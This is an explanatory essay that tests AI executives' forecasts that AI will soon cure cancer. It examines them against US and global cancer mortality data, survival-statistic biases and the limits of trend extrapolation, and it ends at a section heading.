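# Whether AI could sharply lower deaths from cancer and other diseases, and the risks of counting on it

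## The claim that AI will end cancer, and the measures needed to judge it

Cancer is a large group of diseases in which the body's cells multiply without control and invade other tissues. They kill roughly ten million people a year. Since the mid-2020s, the heads of the leading artificial-intelligence (AI) companies have predicted that their systems will help cure cancer and most other major diseases within about ten years. Many physicians and drug developers expect AI to be useful to medicine but think that timeline is unrealistic. Whether the prediction is right matters to patients and to the governments that plan health care. It also affects how fast AI development should go, because AI companies cite earlier cures as one of the main benefits that justify its risks.

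### What the AI companies have claimed

The most far-reaching version of the claim comes from a video for prospective investors, released on 10 November 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a former biologist, as saying of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Taken literally, that means before the end of 2036. He also said that humanity could create "an age of miracles" if "we do this right", but he did not attach that condition to the date.

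The company was more careful in writing. Anthropic's seven founders told investors in a letter that AI would greatly accelerate biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. That sentence gives no date and does not mention mental illness. LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests in filing* quotes the same wording from the prospectus, the offer document Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator.

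Amodei's own statements in 2026 vary a good deal. In July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years' worth of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. Later in the summer he wrote on X that it would be possible to cure most human disease in "~5-10 years". (CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* dates that post to August, Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It* to September.) In mid-August he conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. He wrote, in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", that most people thought it deceptive, and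 that actually curing cancer would work instead. The investor video came three months later. On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, he was cautious again. Business Today reports him saying that powerful AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade", but that results so far were early and clinical trials still took time.

Other AI leaders have made similar forecasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that curing all disease with the help of AI was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". *Will AI solve medicine?*, a long and mostly sceptical discussion of drug development by Dattani and Trefethen, starts from that remark. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was more tentative, writing in 2025 that AI running on ten gigawatts of computing power could perhaps work out how to cure cancer.

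### The first replies, and who has what at stake

Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, answered the video within days. He wrote that AI can contribute to the treatment of cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness, but that curing them all in ten years is impossible. Guzmán, in *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción*, quotes him as adding that it was unclear whether people like Amodei knew so little about medicine or were deliberately misleading the public.

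Lauterbach is himself optimistic about AI. In January 2025, while still minister, he predicted that the combination of digital records, research data and AI would let medicine essentially cure cancer and dementia, or at least make them rare, in 20 to 30 years, as ExtremNews' *Lauterbach* reported at the time. He and Amodei therefore differ by one or two decades, a narrower gap than the word "impossible" suggests. He also has interests of his own, since the electronic patient record he called central to that forecast was his ministry's project. He now chairs the research committee of the German parliament. Presse Augsburg's *Lauterbach wirft Regierung zu wenig Ehrgeiz bei KI-Förderung vor* describes his campaign for much higher German spending on home-grown AI models and his warnings to German industry against relying on American suppliers.

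Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote more politely on X that a cure on that schedule "would be amazing" but is "not likely". Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* reports his two reasons: scientists still understand only a small part of biology, and "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that trials in people determine how long the whole process takes. Ricks has some reason to stress how hard drug development is, because his company earns its money from the existing way of doing it. But Lilly is also a customer of Anthropic and gives its employees access to Claude, and wallstreetONLINE's *KI soll Krebs heilen* reports that Lilly and the chip-maker Nvidia plan to invest up to $1 billion over five years in AI research. Ricks would be unlikely to back that spending if he wanted to talk AI down, so his doubt about the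 date carries some extra weight.

Press accounts of the backlash often include a blunter verdict, "complete BS", from Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, but he was not responding to Amodei's video. Mint reports that he was talking about a conversation with an unnamed technology leader who had claimed that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years. Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies without getting a working drug.

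Amodei's stake is the largest and the easiest to see. He was speaking in a sales presentation for a share sale that went on to raise $81.3 billion. Anthropic has bought several biotechnology start-ups and begun its own drug discovery, so it would profit directly if people believed that AI finds medicines. It has also told prospective investors that its health work will improve public feeling about AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*. But Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and his co-founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, and Amodei traces his interest in the subject to his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. Hassabis and Altman have comparable stakes. Hassabis also founded Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and OpenAI was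 seeking partners for data centres on the ten-gigawatt scale when Altman wrote about them.

None of this settles who is right, which is a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on anyone's sincerity. That requires the claim to be precise enough to test.

### Three claims in one

"AI will cure cancer" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that AI speeds up research. A stronger one is that AI lowers death rates enough to show up in the statistics. The strongest is that AI eliminates the disease, so that hardly anyone gets it or dies of it.

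Speakers switch between these claims, often without noticing. The Argument, an online magazine, has pointed out that when Hassabis talks of curing cancer, he means tools such as AlphaFold, which could help scientists develop treatments gradually. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, is narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task. Claude and ChatGPT are general-purpose AI, able to do many kinds of mental work. Protein shapes matter because most drugs work by acting on a particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, called the drug target. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which is strong evidence for the claim about research but very little evidence for the claim about elimination.

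Another example from the founders' letter is the claim that Anthropic's tools can cut the time needed to write up a clinical trial "from months to minutes". Even if that is right, researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and follow them for years, and the drug may fail at the end.

A disease can also keep killing people after a cure exists. Antibiotics have cured tuberculosis since the middle of the twentieth century, but it still kills more than a million people a year because many patients get the drugs late or never. The claim in Amodei's summer post that it will be *possible* to cure most disease would be true in such a world, but his November sentence would be false, because "relics of the past" is a claim of elimination. Medicine has eliminated only one human disease, smallpox, which was caused by a single virus and had an effective vaccine.

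Cancer is much harder to eradicate. Each type starts in a particular kind of cell and grows because of particular genetic damage, so a drug that works against one type may do nothing against another. Pathologists distinguish more than 100 types of tumour in the brain alone. The cells within one tumour also differ and keep mutating, so a drug that kills most of them can leave a few resistant cells from which the tumour grows back. Because cancer arises from the patient's own cells, there is usually no germ to eliminate, though a few cancers, including most cervical cancer, start with a viral infection. Amodei has acknowledged that this variety and adaptability make cancer especially hard to eradicate. A single cure for all cancers is therefore very unlikely, and "ending cancer" would in practice require many separate successes.

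The replies to Amodei mostly dispute the claim that AI will eliminate cancer within ten years. Ricks and Lauterbach both accept that AI speeds up research. The intermediate claim, about death rates, gets the least attention in these exchanges, and it matters most to people who will fall ill in the next ten or twenty years.

### How trials test a treatment

Before a new drug can lower death rates, it has to pass three phases of trials in people. In phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group, often a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. In phase II, they treat more patients, perhaps a few hundred, and look for the first evidence that the drug works. In phase III, they try to confirm that evidence by randomly assigning hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or the best existing treatment, so that the two groups differ only by chance and by treatment.

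Every serious trial has a primary endpoint, the outcome that the researchers designed it to test and declared in advance. Declaring it in advance guards against researchers choosing, after seeing the results, an outcome that looks good only by chance. If a worthless drug is judged on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

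The outcome patients care about most is death, but deaths can take years to accumulate, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier outcome that stands in for death or illness. For a drug, this might be whether the tumour shrinks. For a screening programme, which tests people without symptoms, it might be the stage of the cancers found or the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result.

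A surrogate can improve while the death rate stays the same, as when a tumour shrinks and then grows back just as fast. Some surrogates are weaker still. In *Founder Mode*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad warns against being impressed when a treatment draws more immune cells to a tumour, which by itself is little evidence that the patient is better off. This will matter for AI because any new technology's early results are mostly surrogate results.

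### Why survival can rise while nobody lives longer

Outside trials, public discussion of progress against cancer relies on three statistics. Incidence is the number of new diagnoses per 100,000 people a year. The death rate is the number of deaths per 100,000 people a year. Five-year survival is the share of diagnosed patients still alive five years later; statisticians usually report "relative" survival, which compares the patients with similar people who do not have cancer. Survival is an unreliable measure of progress over time, although it is the figure patients hear from their doctors and seems like the natural measure of a cure.

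Suppose a man has a cancer that will kill him at 70. In one case, he develops symptoms and his doctor finds the tumour when he is 67. In the other, a screening test finds the same tumour when he is 64, but treatment doesn't help and he still dies at 70.

| | Tumour found at 67 | Tumour found at 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age at death | 70 | 70 |
| Years lived after diagnosis | 3 | 6 |
| Alive five years after diagnosis? | No | Yes |

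If every patient were like him, the screening test would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without extending anyone's life. Patients would only learn about their cancer three years earlier. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias. Relative survival does not remove it, because it is also measured from diagnosis. Prasad makes the same point about individual patients who believe that an experimental treatment has cured them. If a scan picked up the tumour by accident, the published survival figures for people who came to a doctor with seizures do not show how long that patient would have lived without the treatment.

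Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death, distorts survival rates in a second way. A tumour may, for instance, grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Suppose 100 people a year develop a dangerous cancer and 40 are alive five years later. A more sensitive test then finds another 100 tumours, all harmless, and all of those patients are alive after five years. Survival rises from 40% to 70% (140 of 200) and incidence doubles, but there are still 60 deaths. In addition, 100 healthy people have become cancer patients, many of whom will have had surgery or drugs they did not need. An AI system that is very good at spotting small abnormalities could produce figures like these, so a rise in survival after its introduction would be weak evidence that it had prevented deaths.

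Death rates largely avoid both problems. They count deaths in the whole population, so neither an earlier date of diagnosis nor the detection of harmless tumours can lower them. They do need to be corrected for age. Suppose cancer kills 50 per 100,000 people under 65 each year and 1,000 per 100,000 of those over 65. If the older group is 15% of the population, the overall rate is 192.5 per 100,000. If that group grows to 20%, the rate rises by about a quarter, to 240, although nobody's risk at any given age has changed. Statisticians therefore compute an age-standardised death rate by applying each age group's death rate to a fixed age structure, so that years and countries can be compared. With the shares held at 85% and 15%, the standardised rate is 192.5 in both years.

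Survival is a sound measure in randomised treatment trials, where researchers measure it from the day of assignment for both groups, so longer survival means longer life. Screening trials need to compare deaths from the cancer among everyone assigned to each group, diagnosed or not.

The age-standardised death rate has weaknesses too. It responds slowly, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to a new technology, such as a decline in smoking decades earlier. It would also be a poor measure for mental illness, which seldom appears as the cause on a death certificate. For cancer, though, the public claims should be judged by this rate. Elimination within a decade would bring it close to zero by late 2036. For the more modest claim to be true, the rate must fall faster than it would have without AI.

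## What has lowered cancer death rates since 1991

In the United States, the age-standardised death rate from cancer rose for most of the twentieth century, peaked in 1991, and had fallen by 34% by 2023. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's annual report on the disease (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the fall averted 4.8 million deaths and attributes it to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. How much each contributed matters for the claims about AI, because AI can help to find tumours and drugs but has little to do with whether people smoke.

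### The American record

Cancer killed 613,352 Americans in 2023. That was 4,981 more than the year before, because the population had grown and aged, but the age-standardised death rate fell by 1.5%, to 141.4 per 100,000. Siegel and her co-authors expect about 626,000 deaths in 2026.

Five-year relative survival has also risen, from 49% in the mid-1970s to 63% in the mid-1990s and 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. It rose most for some of the deadliest cancers. Since the mid-1990s, survival has gone from 7% to 22% in liver cancer, from 15% to 28% in lung cancer, and from 32% to 62% in myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow.

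The American Cancer Society headlined the 70% figure in its *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), a press release in which Siegel called it a "stunning victory". Her paper is more careful and treats death rates as the better indicator of progress. Survival rates can rise partly because doctors find more of the milder cancers, as happened with pancreatic cancer. Its five-year survival rose from 4% to 13%, but over the same period doctors found more neuroendocrine tumours, a much milder kind, often while scanning patients for other reasons. These tumours went from 4% to 10% of cases. About 72% of patients with them survive five years, compared with 8% of patients with the common kind. At those survival rates, the change in the mix alone accounts for almost four of the nine percentage points gained.

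Survival doubled from 17% to 35% among people whose cancer had already spread to distant organs at diagnosis. Earlier detection explains less of the gain in this group. The figures may somewhat overstate the progress, because modern scanners pick up small amounts of spread that older ones missed, which moves patients with milder disease into the advanced group.

### How researchers count deaths that did not happen

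The 4.8 million averted deaths are an estimate, since nobody can observe an averted death. Siegel and her co-authors took the death rate for each age group in the peak year, which was 1990 for men and 1991 for women. They multiplied it by the number of people of that age and sex in each later year to get the deaths expected if rates had stayed at their peak. Then they subtracted the actual deaths and added up the differences through 2023.

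Suppose the peak cancer death rate among men in their early seventies was 1,000 per 100,000, and a later year has 4 million men of that age. At the peak rate, 40,000 of them would die of cancer. If 26,000 do, the estimate for that group and year is 14,000 deaths averted. Men account for 3.26 million of all deaths averted, about two-thirds of the total, because their rate peaked higher and fell faster.

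An averted cancer death is not necessarily a cure. A woman who would have died of lung cancer at 62 counts as one averted death whether she instead dies of heart disease at 70 or lives to 95.

The calculation also assumes that without progress the rate would have stayed at its peak for more than thirty years. Starting from the peak makes the fall look as large as possible. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that the rate among American men was 249.3 per 100,000 in 1970, 279.8 in 1990 and 221.1 in 2006, so the fall by 2006 was 21% measured from 1990 but only 11% measured from 1970. Much of the earlier rise was lung cancer caused by tobacco. Part of the progress since 1991 is therefore the end of that epidemic, which saved just as many lives but is weaker evidence of what medicine can do.

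Assuming a constant death rate can also understate the improvement, because some rates would have kept rising. Breast cancer killed 48 per 100,000 American women in 1975 and 27 in 2019. It became more common over that period, and Caswell-Jin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Breast Cancer Mortality in the US*, estimate that without new screening and treatment the 2019 rate would have been 64. By their estimate, the improvement is 37 deaths per 100,000, compared with 21 if the rate had otherwise stayed constant.

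### Smoking and its long delay

The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023. Lung cancer death rates began falling much later. The rate among men peaked in 1990 and has since fallen by 62%. Women took up smoking later and were slower to quit, so their rate peaked in 2002 and has since fallen by 38%.

The delay is long because lung cancer usually develops after decades of accumulated genetic damage, and people who quit keep some of the extra risk. In hospital records from 2023, a third of people newly diagnosed with any cancer were former smokers, more than twice the share who still smoked. A good part of the fall in deaths in the 1990s and 2000s therefore resulted from decisions people and governments made in the 1960s and early 1970s.

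*Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Castle and 21 co-authors, *JAMA Oncology*, December 2024) is the most systematic attempt to estimate how much each of these efforts contributed. The researchers used national data on smoking, screening, treatment and survival in computer models that simulate successive generations of Americans. For each of five cancers, they compared the deaths expected with the advances in prevention, screening and treatment since 1975 to the deaths expected without them. The table gives the results as reported in the National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024).

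| Cancer | Deaths expected without advances, 1975–2020 | Deaths averted | What averted them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung | 9.2 million | 3.45 million | Less smoking 98%, treatment 2% |
| Breast | 2.71 million | 1 million | Treatment 75%, screening 25% |
| Colorectal | 3.45 million | 940,000 | Screening 79%, treatment 21% |
| Prostate | 1.01 million | 360,000 | Screening 56%, treatment 44% |
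| Cervical | 370,000 | 160,000 | Screening, almost entirely |

In the models, these advances averted 5.94 million deaths, 80% of them through prevention and screening. Based on the table, reduced smoking accounts for about 57% of the total, screening for 23% and treatment for 20%. Most of that imbalance comes from lung cancer. In the other four cancers, screening accounts for about 55% of the averted deaths and treatment for 45%.

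The 80% figure covers only five cancers, which cause less than half of all cancer deaths, and it can't be assumed to hold for the rest. The researchers chose the five partly because doctors have ways to prevent, detect or treat them. Drugs made most of the difference in several of the cancers they left out. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, drugs that block the faulty enzyme driving the disease raised five-year survival from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70%. The death rate from melanoma, a skin cancer, had been flat for two decades when new drugs for advanced cases arrived. It then fell by nearly 6% a year between 2013 and 2017, although the decline has since slowed.

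Goddard and Castle's total is also larger than the American Cancer Society's, even though it covers only five cancers. The two calculations start in different years and use different assumptions about how many people would have died without progress. For breast cancer alone, Siegel and her co-authors count 546,000 deaths averted since the 1989 peak, while the modeled figure is about a million since 1975. Neither figure is wrong, but they measure different things, so subtracting one from the other or treating them as equivalent would be misleading.

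### Screening and treatment

Screening lowers deaths by preventing some cancers and finding others earlier. In the cervix and bowel, doctors can find and remove growths before they become cancer, so incidence falls as well. The American death rate from colorectal cancer has dropped by 55% among men since 1980 and by 60% among women since 1969, though less smoking and better treatment also contributed. In the breast and prostate, screening mostly finds cancers that already exist, so it helps only if earlier treatment works better. It also risks overdiagnosis, which Goddard and Castle's estimates leave out.

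The breast cancer models cover treatment in the most detail. Caswell-Jin and her co-authors had four research teams simulate American women aged 30 to 79, using clinical trials to estimate how well each treatment works. The teams ran their models with every combination of mammography, treatment of early disease and treatment of metastatic disease (cancer that has spread to distant organs). On average, the 2019 death rate was 58% lower with all three than with none.

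| Share of the reduction in breast cancer deaths | Average of the four models | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment of stage I to III disease | 47% | 35–60% |
| Treatment of metastatic disease | 29% | 19–33% |
| Mammography screening | 25% | 21–33% |

The four models give similar estimates of the total, from 55% to 61%, but their estimates of each measure's share differ much more. Some of this difference is unavoidable because the measures' effects overlap. If a mammogram finds a woman's tumour early and a drug then stops it from returning, both helped save her life. The teams divided the credit by comparing what each measure would have achieved alone, which is reasonable, but there are other ways to divide it.

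Goddard and Castle also credit screening with a quarter of the reduction in breast cancer deaths. Their estimate is hardly independent confirmation, since they used models from the same research consortium and Caswell-Jin was a co-author.

In the breast cancer study, treating earlier stages prevented more deaths than treating metastatic disease, even though most new drugs were for metastatic disease. Of the 30 breast cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020, 26 were for metastatic disease and only 4 for earlier stages. Metastatic treatment usually extends life without curing the cancer. Median survival after the cancer had spread rose from 1.9 years in 2000 to 3.2 years in 2019, according to estimates from the study's models. Some drugs are first proven in metastatic disease and later used in early disease, so the number of new approvals is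 a poor guide to how many lives the drugs will eventually save.

The benefit also depends heavily on the tumour. The death rate fell by 71% for tumours whose cells carried two well-known drug targets, the oestrogen receptor and a growth protein called HER2, but by only 39% for tumours with neither. In that second group, screening contributed as much to the decline as treating early disease. A new target for those tumours would be valuable, and AI developers hope to speed up the search for drug targets.

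### The dispute over lung cancer drugs

Goddard and Castle credit treatment with only 2% of the lung cancer deaths averted, but many oncologists regard lung cancer as one of the great recent successes of drug treatment. Over the past decade, incidence fell by 3% a year among men and 1.3% among women, while death rates fell by 4.7% and 3.5%. Fewer new cases therefore cannot explain all of the recent decline in deaths, and people with lung cancer must also have been living longer.

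In 2020, Nadia Howlader and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that new drugs were a large part of the reason lung cancer death rates had fallen. They used cancer-registry records from 2001 to 2016 and linked each death to the original diagnosis so they could separate the two main forms of the disease. In non-small-cell lung cancer, the more common form, doctors began around 2013 to test tumours routinely for mutations that certain drugs act on. According to *Healthcare disparities, screening, and molecular testing in the changing landscape*, a review of the field, men's death rate from this form fell by 3.2% a year from 2006 to 2013 and by 6.3% a year over the next three years. Women's death rate fell by 2.3% a year in the first period and 5.9% a year in the second.

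Doctors had no such drugs for small-cell lung cancer, and *NSCLC as the Paradigm of Precision Medicine at Its Finest* notes that deaths from it fell about as fast as new cases did, with no similar acceleration. If better general care had been responsible, one would expect it to have helped patients with both forms.

But this argument still relies on timing. *Association of Stage Shift and Population Mortality Among Patients* objects that Howlader and her co-authors offered no direct evidence that the drugs lowered the death rate. Earlier diagnosis is another possible cause, as is immunotherapy, which helps the patient's immune system attack the tumour and reached lung cancer patients in the same years. The evidence for a faster decline also covers only two or three years. The drugs very probably helped, since trials had shown that they work in the right patients, but their share of the decline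 is uncertain.

The disagreement with Goddard and Castle is smaller than it looks. They added up deaths over 45 years, and for most of that time lung cancer treatment did little more than ease symptoms, so even a large improvement after 2013 would barely change their total. Howlader and her co-authors instead asked why the decline sped up at the end of that period.

Treatment seems to matter more now than it used to. *US cancer deaths prevented due to survival improvements* (Shiels, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many deaths were prevented by better survival at each stage of disease among people diagnosed from 2010 to 2019. Siegel and her co-authors cite a figure of nearly 174,000 for that decade, or about 3% of the country's cancer deaths over the period, which numbered roughly 600,000 a year.

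### Whether AI played any part

None of these studies measured an effect of AI, so they cannot rule one out. But AI probably contributed very little to the fall in death rates through 2023. The decline began three decades earlier, and its known causes are tobacco control, long-established screening tests and drugs that researchers developed without modern AI. DeepMind released AlphaFold's first large set of protein structures in 2021. No drug designed with AlphaFold's help passed its trials and reached many thousands of patients within the next two years, which it would have needed to do to affect the death rate.

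AI might have had a faster effect by helping doctors read scans, and any such benefit would be included in the share credited to screening. Very few of the deaths prevented would appear in the statistics yet, because a cancer that software caught in 2021 would usually not have killed the patient by 2023 anyway. AI therefore accounts for close to none of the 34% fall. The American record doesn't show whether AI can lower death rates later.

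### What is getting worse

Several common cancers are becoming more frequent in the United States, including cancers of the breast, prostate, pancreas and uterus. The increase is partly due to changes in detection. When official advice turned against routine prostate screening, recorded incidence of prostate cancer fell by almost 40% between 2007 and 2014, largely because doctors found fewer tumours that caused no symptoms. It has since risen by about 3% a year. Prostate cancers that have already spread to distant organs are increasing faster, by 5.6% a year. Overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain that rise, although more sensitive scans may contribute.

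Colorectal cancer in younger adults gets the most public attention. Among Americans under 50, incidence rose by 1.3% a year from the mid-1990s to 2019 and by 6.4% a year after that. The acceleration is probably due to people starting screening at 45 instead of 50, which found cancers that were already there. Earlier screening does less to explain the death rate, which has been rising by about 1% a year among adults under 55. The numbers are still small, with about 3,900 deaths among people aged 20 to 49 in 2023, or 7% of all colorectal cancer deaths.

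Other rich countries have the same problem. *Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults* covers people aged 25 to 49 in 15 countries. It projects that death rates from all cancers combined will fall in every country, but that colorectal cancer deaths will rise in several, including the United States. In Britain the projected rise is 27% among men and 21% among women.

Death rates also differ widely by race. Between 2019 and 2023, cancer killed 176 of every 100,000 Native Americans a year, compared with 167 for Black Americans, 151 for White Americans, and 93 for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Black women are slightly less likely than White women to get breast cancer, but their death rate from it is 37% higher. They are less likely to have their tumours found early and less likely to get good care.

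Kentucky has the highest cancer death rate of any state, 180 per 100,000, and Hawaii has one of the lowest, 122. Hawaii's rate is about a third lower, a gap almost as large as the national decline since 1991. Most of the variation between states comes from lung cancer and follows differences in smoking. Some of the remaining gains also depend on getting existing tests to more people. Lung scans of heavy smokers reduce lung cancer deaths by roughly 16% to 24%, but only 18% of eligible Americans had one in 2022.

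### Cancer deaths worldwide

The reasons cancer death rates have fallen differ from country to country. La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli (2021), in *Progress in cancer epidemiology*, estimate that falling death rates averted nearly 5 million cancer deaths in the European Union between 1989 and 2021. The largest share, 1.7 million, was from stomach cancer. It has become much less common, mainly because refrigeration improved people's diets and fewer people carry the bacterium that causes most cases. Lung cancer accounted for another 1.2 million averted deaths among men but none among women, whose smoking peaked later.

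Worldwide, age-standardised cancer death rates have fallen, but the number of deaths keeps growing. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026), which gives the latest estimates from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, reports 9.8 million deaths and 20.6 million new cases in 2024. The separate Global Burden of Disease study estimates that there were 10.4 million deaths in 2023, up 74% since 1990, according to the press release *Cancer deaths expected to rise to over 18 million in 2050*. Both groups use models to fill large gaps in the data because many countries lack good cancer registries.

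IARC projects about 17.5 million cancer deaths in 2050 if death rates stay the same while the population grows and ages. Freddie Bray of IARC, quoted by the Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), says rates would have to fall by 2% every year to keep the number of deaths steady. Even in the United States, they have fallen by only about 1.5% a year since 2001.

Poorer countries have the most to gain from medicine that already exists. Women there are much less likely to get breast cancer than women in richer countries (34 new cases per 100,000 a year against 54), but more likely to die of it (15 deaths per 100,000 against 12). Many cancer deaths could potentially be avoided without new discoveries by AI or anyone else. Sung and her co-authors cite an estimate that 48% of the world's cancer deaths are potentially avoidable: 33% by reducing known risks such as smoking and infection, and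 15% through earlier detection and better access to treatment.

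## Why past trends are a poor guide to future death rates

Forecasters who extrapolated deaths from cancer and heart disease, meaning that they extended past trends into the future, have often been badly wrong, in both directions. Many sceptics extrapolate when they argue that cancer won't become rare by 2036. The American cancer death rate fell by 34% in 32 years, or about 1.3% a year, and ten more years at that pace would lower it by only about 12%. For cancer to become rare by 2036, the rate would have to fall many times faster than it ever has. Forecasts that extrapolate from the rapid progress of AI have the same weakness as the sceptics' argument.

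### The pace each claim requires

If a death rate falls by the same percentage, r, every year, then after n years it is (1 − r)ⁿ of its starting level. For the period since 1991, (1 − r)³² = 0.66, so r is 1.3%. For the rate to fall by 90% in ten years, (1 − r)¹⁰ would have to equal 0.10, so r would be 20.6%.

The US government's goal lies between these two. In 2022 President Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, a federal research and prevention programme, with the aim of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years. That requires a fall of 2.7% a year. The table applies each pace to the 2023 rate of 141 deaths per 100,000.

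| Pace | Fall per year | Deaths per 100,000 after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average since 1991 | 1.3% | 124 |
| Average since 2001 | 1.5% | 122 |
| Moonshot goal | 2.7% | 107 |
| 90% fall in ten years | 20.6% | 14 |

If cancer deaths fell by 90%, about 60,000 Americans would still die of cancer each year. In the trends that Siegel and colleagues list for the main cancers since 1975, the fastest fall in death rates was 6.4% a year, for melanoma in men between 2013 and 2017. A 90% fall in ten years would require the death rate for all cancers combined to drop more than three times as fast for the whole decade.

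### Why a steady trend can stop

A past fall in a death rate does not by itself cause further falls. The overall cancer death rate is the sum of many separate rates, and each rises or falls for its own reasons. Lung cancer accounts for about 22% of American cancer deaths, and deaths from it fell by 4.1% a year between 2013 and 2023, so it contributed about 0.9 percentage points of the overall annual fall of 1.5%. Deaths from all other cancers together fell by only about 0.8% a year.

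Even if each of these trends continued, the overall decline would slow because the cancers with the fastest-falling death rates would make up a smaller share of the total. With lung cancer deaths falling by 4.1% a year and the rest by 0.8%, the overall decline slows from 1.5% a year to about 1.3% within ten years. The same happens to any total whose parts decline at different steady rates. To keep the total falling by a constant percentage, medicine or public health has to keep adding new improvements.

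Some of the causes of past declines also cannot continue indefinitely. Only 11% of Americans still smoke, so a second fall as large as the one since 1964 is impossible. Past quitting will probably keep lowering lung cancer deaths for years, but the remaining gains are smaller. Among women, the fall in lung cancer deaths has already slowed from 4.0% a year in 2014–2020 to 2.6% since then, although three years is too short to be sure. Deaths from cervical cancer fell by 3.9% a year between 1996 and 2003, but have fallen by only 0.7% a year since.

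New causes of disease can't be predicted from earlier death rates. Deaths from cancers of the tongue, tonsils and upper throat fell for 25 years, levelled off, and have risen by 2.1% a year since 2009, mainly because of a sexually transmitted virus. The death rate from liver cancer, by contrast, rose by 2.6% a year from 2000 to 2015 and then began to fall slightly, around the time doctors gained very effective drugs against hepatitis C, one of the main causes of the disease.

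A forecast can fit past data closely and still fail within a few years, because the causes behind the trend may change. By 2013, melanoma death rates had been flat for 25 years, which supported a forecast of no change. New drugs then brought deaths down, and within four years the rate had fallen by more than 20%. Extending that new trend from 2017 would have predicted a further fall of about 31% by 2023, but the actual fall was about 7%.

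A long, smooth trend is still some evidence that its causes are durable. But to estimate how much longer the trend will last, a forecaster has to examine those causes.

### How statisticians find a change of slope

Most of these percentages come from joinpoint regression, the standard method in cancer statistics for finding the years in which a trend changed. It takes the natural logarithm of the death rate, because a rate that changes by a constant percentage is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It then fits a series of straight segments that meet at points called joinpoints. If a segment has slope b, the annual percentage change is 100 × (eᵇ − 1), so a slope of −0.0151 is a fall of 1.5% a year.

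It is hard to decide how many bends to allow, because more bends always fit the data better, and with enough of them the line would follow every random wobble. The Spanish study *Early- versus late-onset mortality trends in breast and female genital cancers* used the program's usual safeguards, allowing at most four bends, or joinpoints, for 26 years of data and testing each additional one with a permutation test. In this test, the program fits the simpler line and shuffles the leftover errors many times to create artificial data without the extra bend. It keeps the extra bend if adding one rarely improves the fit to the shuffled data as much as it improved the fit to the real data.

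*Demographic and regional disparities in cancer cachexia-related mortality in the USA* used a different safeguard, a score that rises with better fit and falls with each additional bend, or joinpoint, in the trend line. The study also required at least two observations between a joinpoint and either end of the series. A method with this rule can't detect a change that began last year.

Siegel and colleagues found that American deaths from all cancers rose 0.5% a year from 1975 to 1991, fell 1.0% a year until 2001, and then fell 1.5% a year until 2023. Their method shows when these trends changed, but not why, or how likely another change is. Siegel and colleagues use it to project deaths only three years beyond their last data. They also had to leave 2020 out of their trends in new diagnoses, because the program was not designed for a disruption as large as the pandemic.

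The newest segment of a trend is often the least reliable, and it is the one that forecasters extend. The National Cancer Institute's 2023 press release *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden’s Cancer Moonshot goal* describes an analysis of deaths from 2000 to 2019. Its last segment was a fall of 2.3% a year between 2016 and 2019. The researchers extended that pace and projected a fall of 44% by 2047, not far short of the Moonshot goal. Siegel's longer series, which runs to 2023, has no such faster segment. At her rate of 1.5% a year, the fall over 25 years would be 31%.

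The two analyses start in different years and use different population estimates, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the more hopeful projection was based on only four years of data. Official summaries also reported a slower decline in later years. AuntMinnie's *NCI reports downward trend in U.S. cancer deaths* describes an accelerating decline that had reached 2.1% a year in 2015–2019. The American Hospital Association's *Report finds steady decline in cancer death rates*, which summarises a later edition of the same annual report, gives 1.7% a year for men and 1.3% for women in 2018–2022.

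### Plans to halve the cancer death rate

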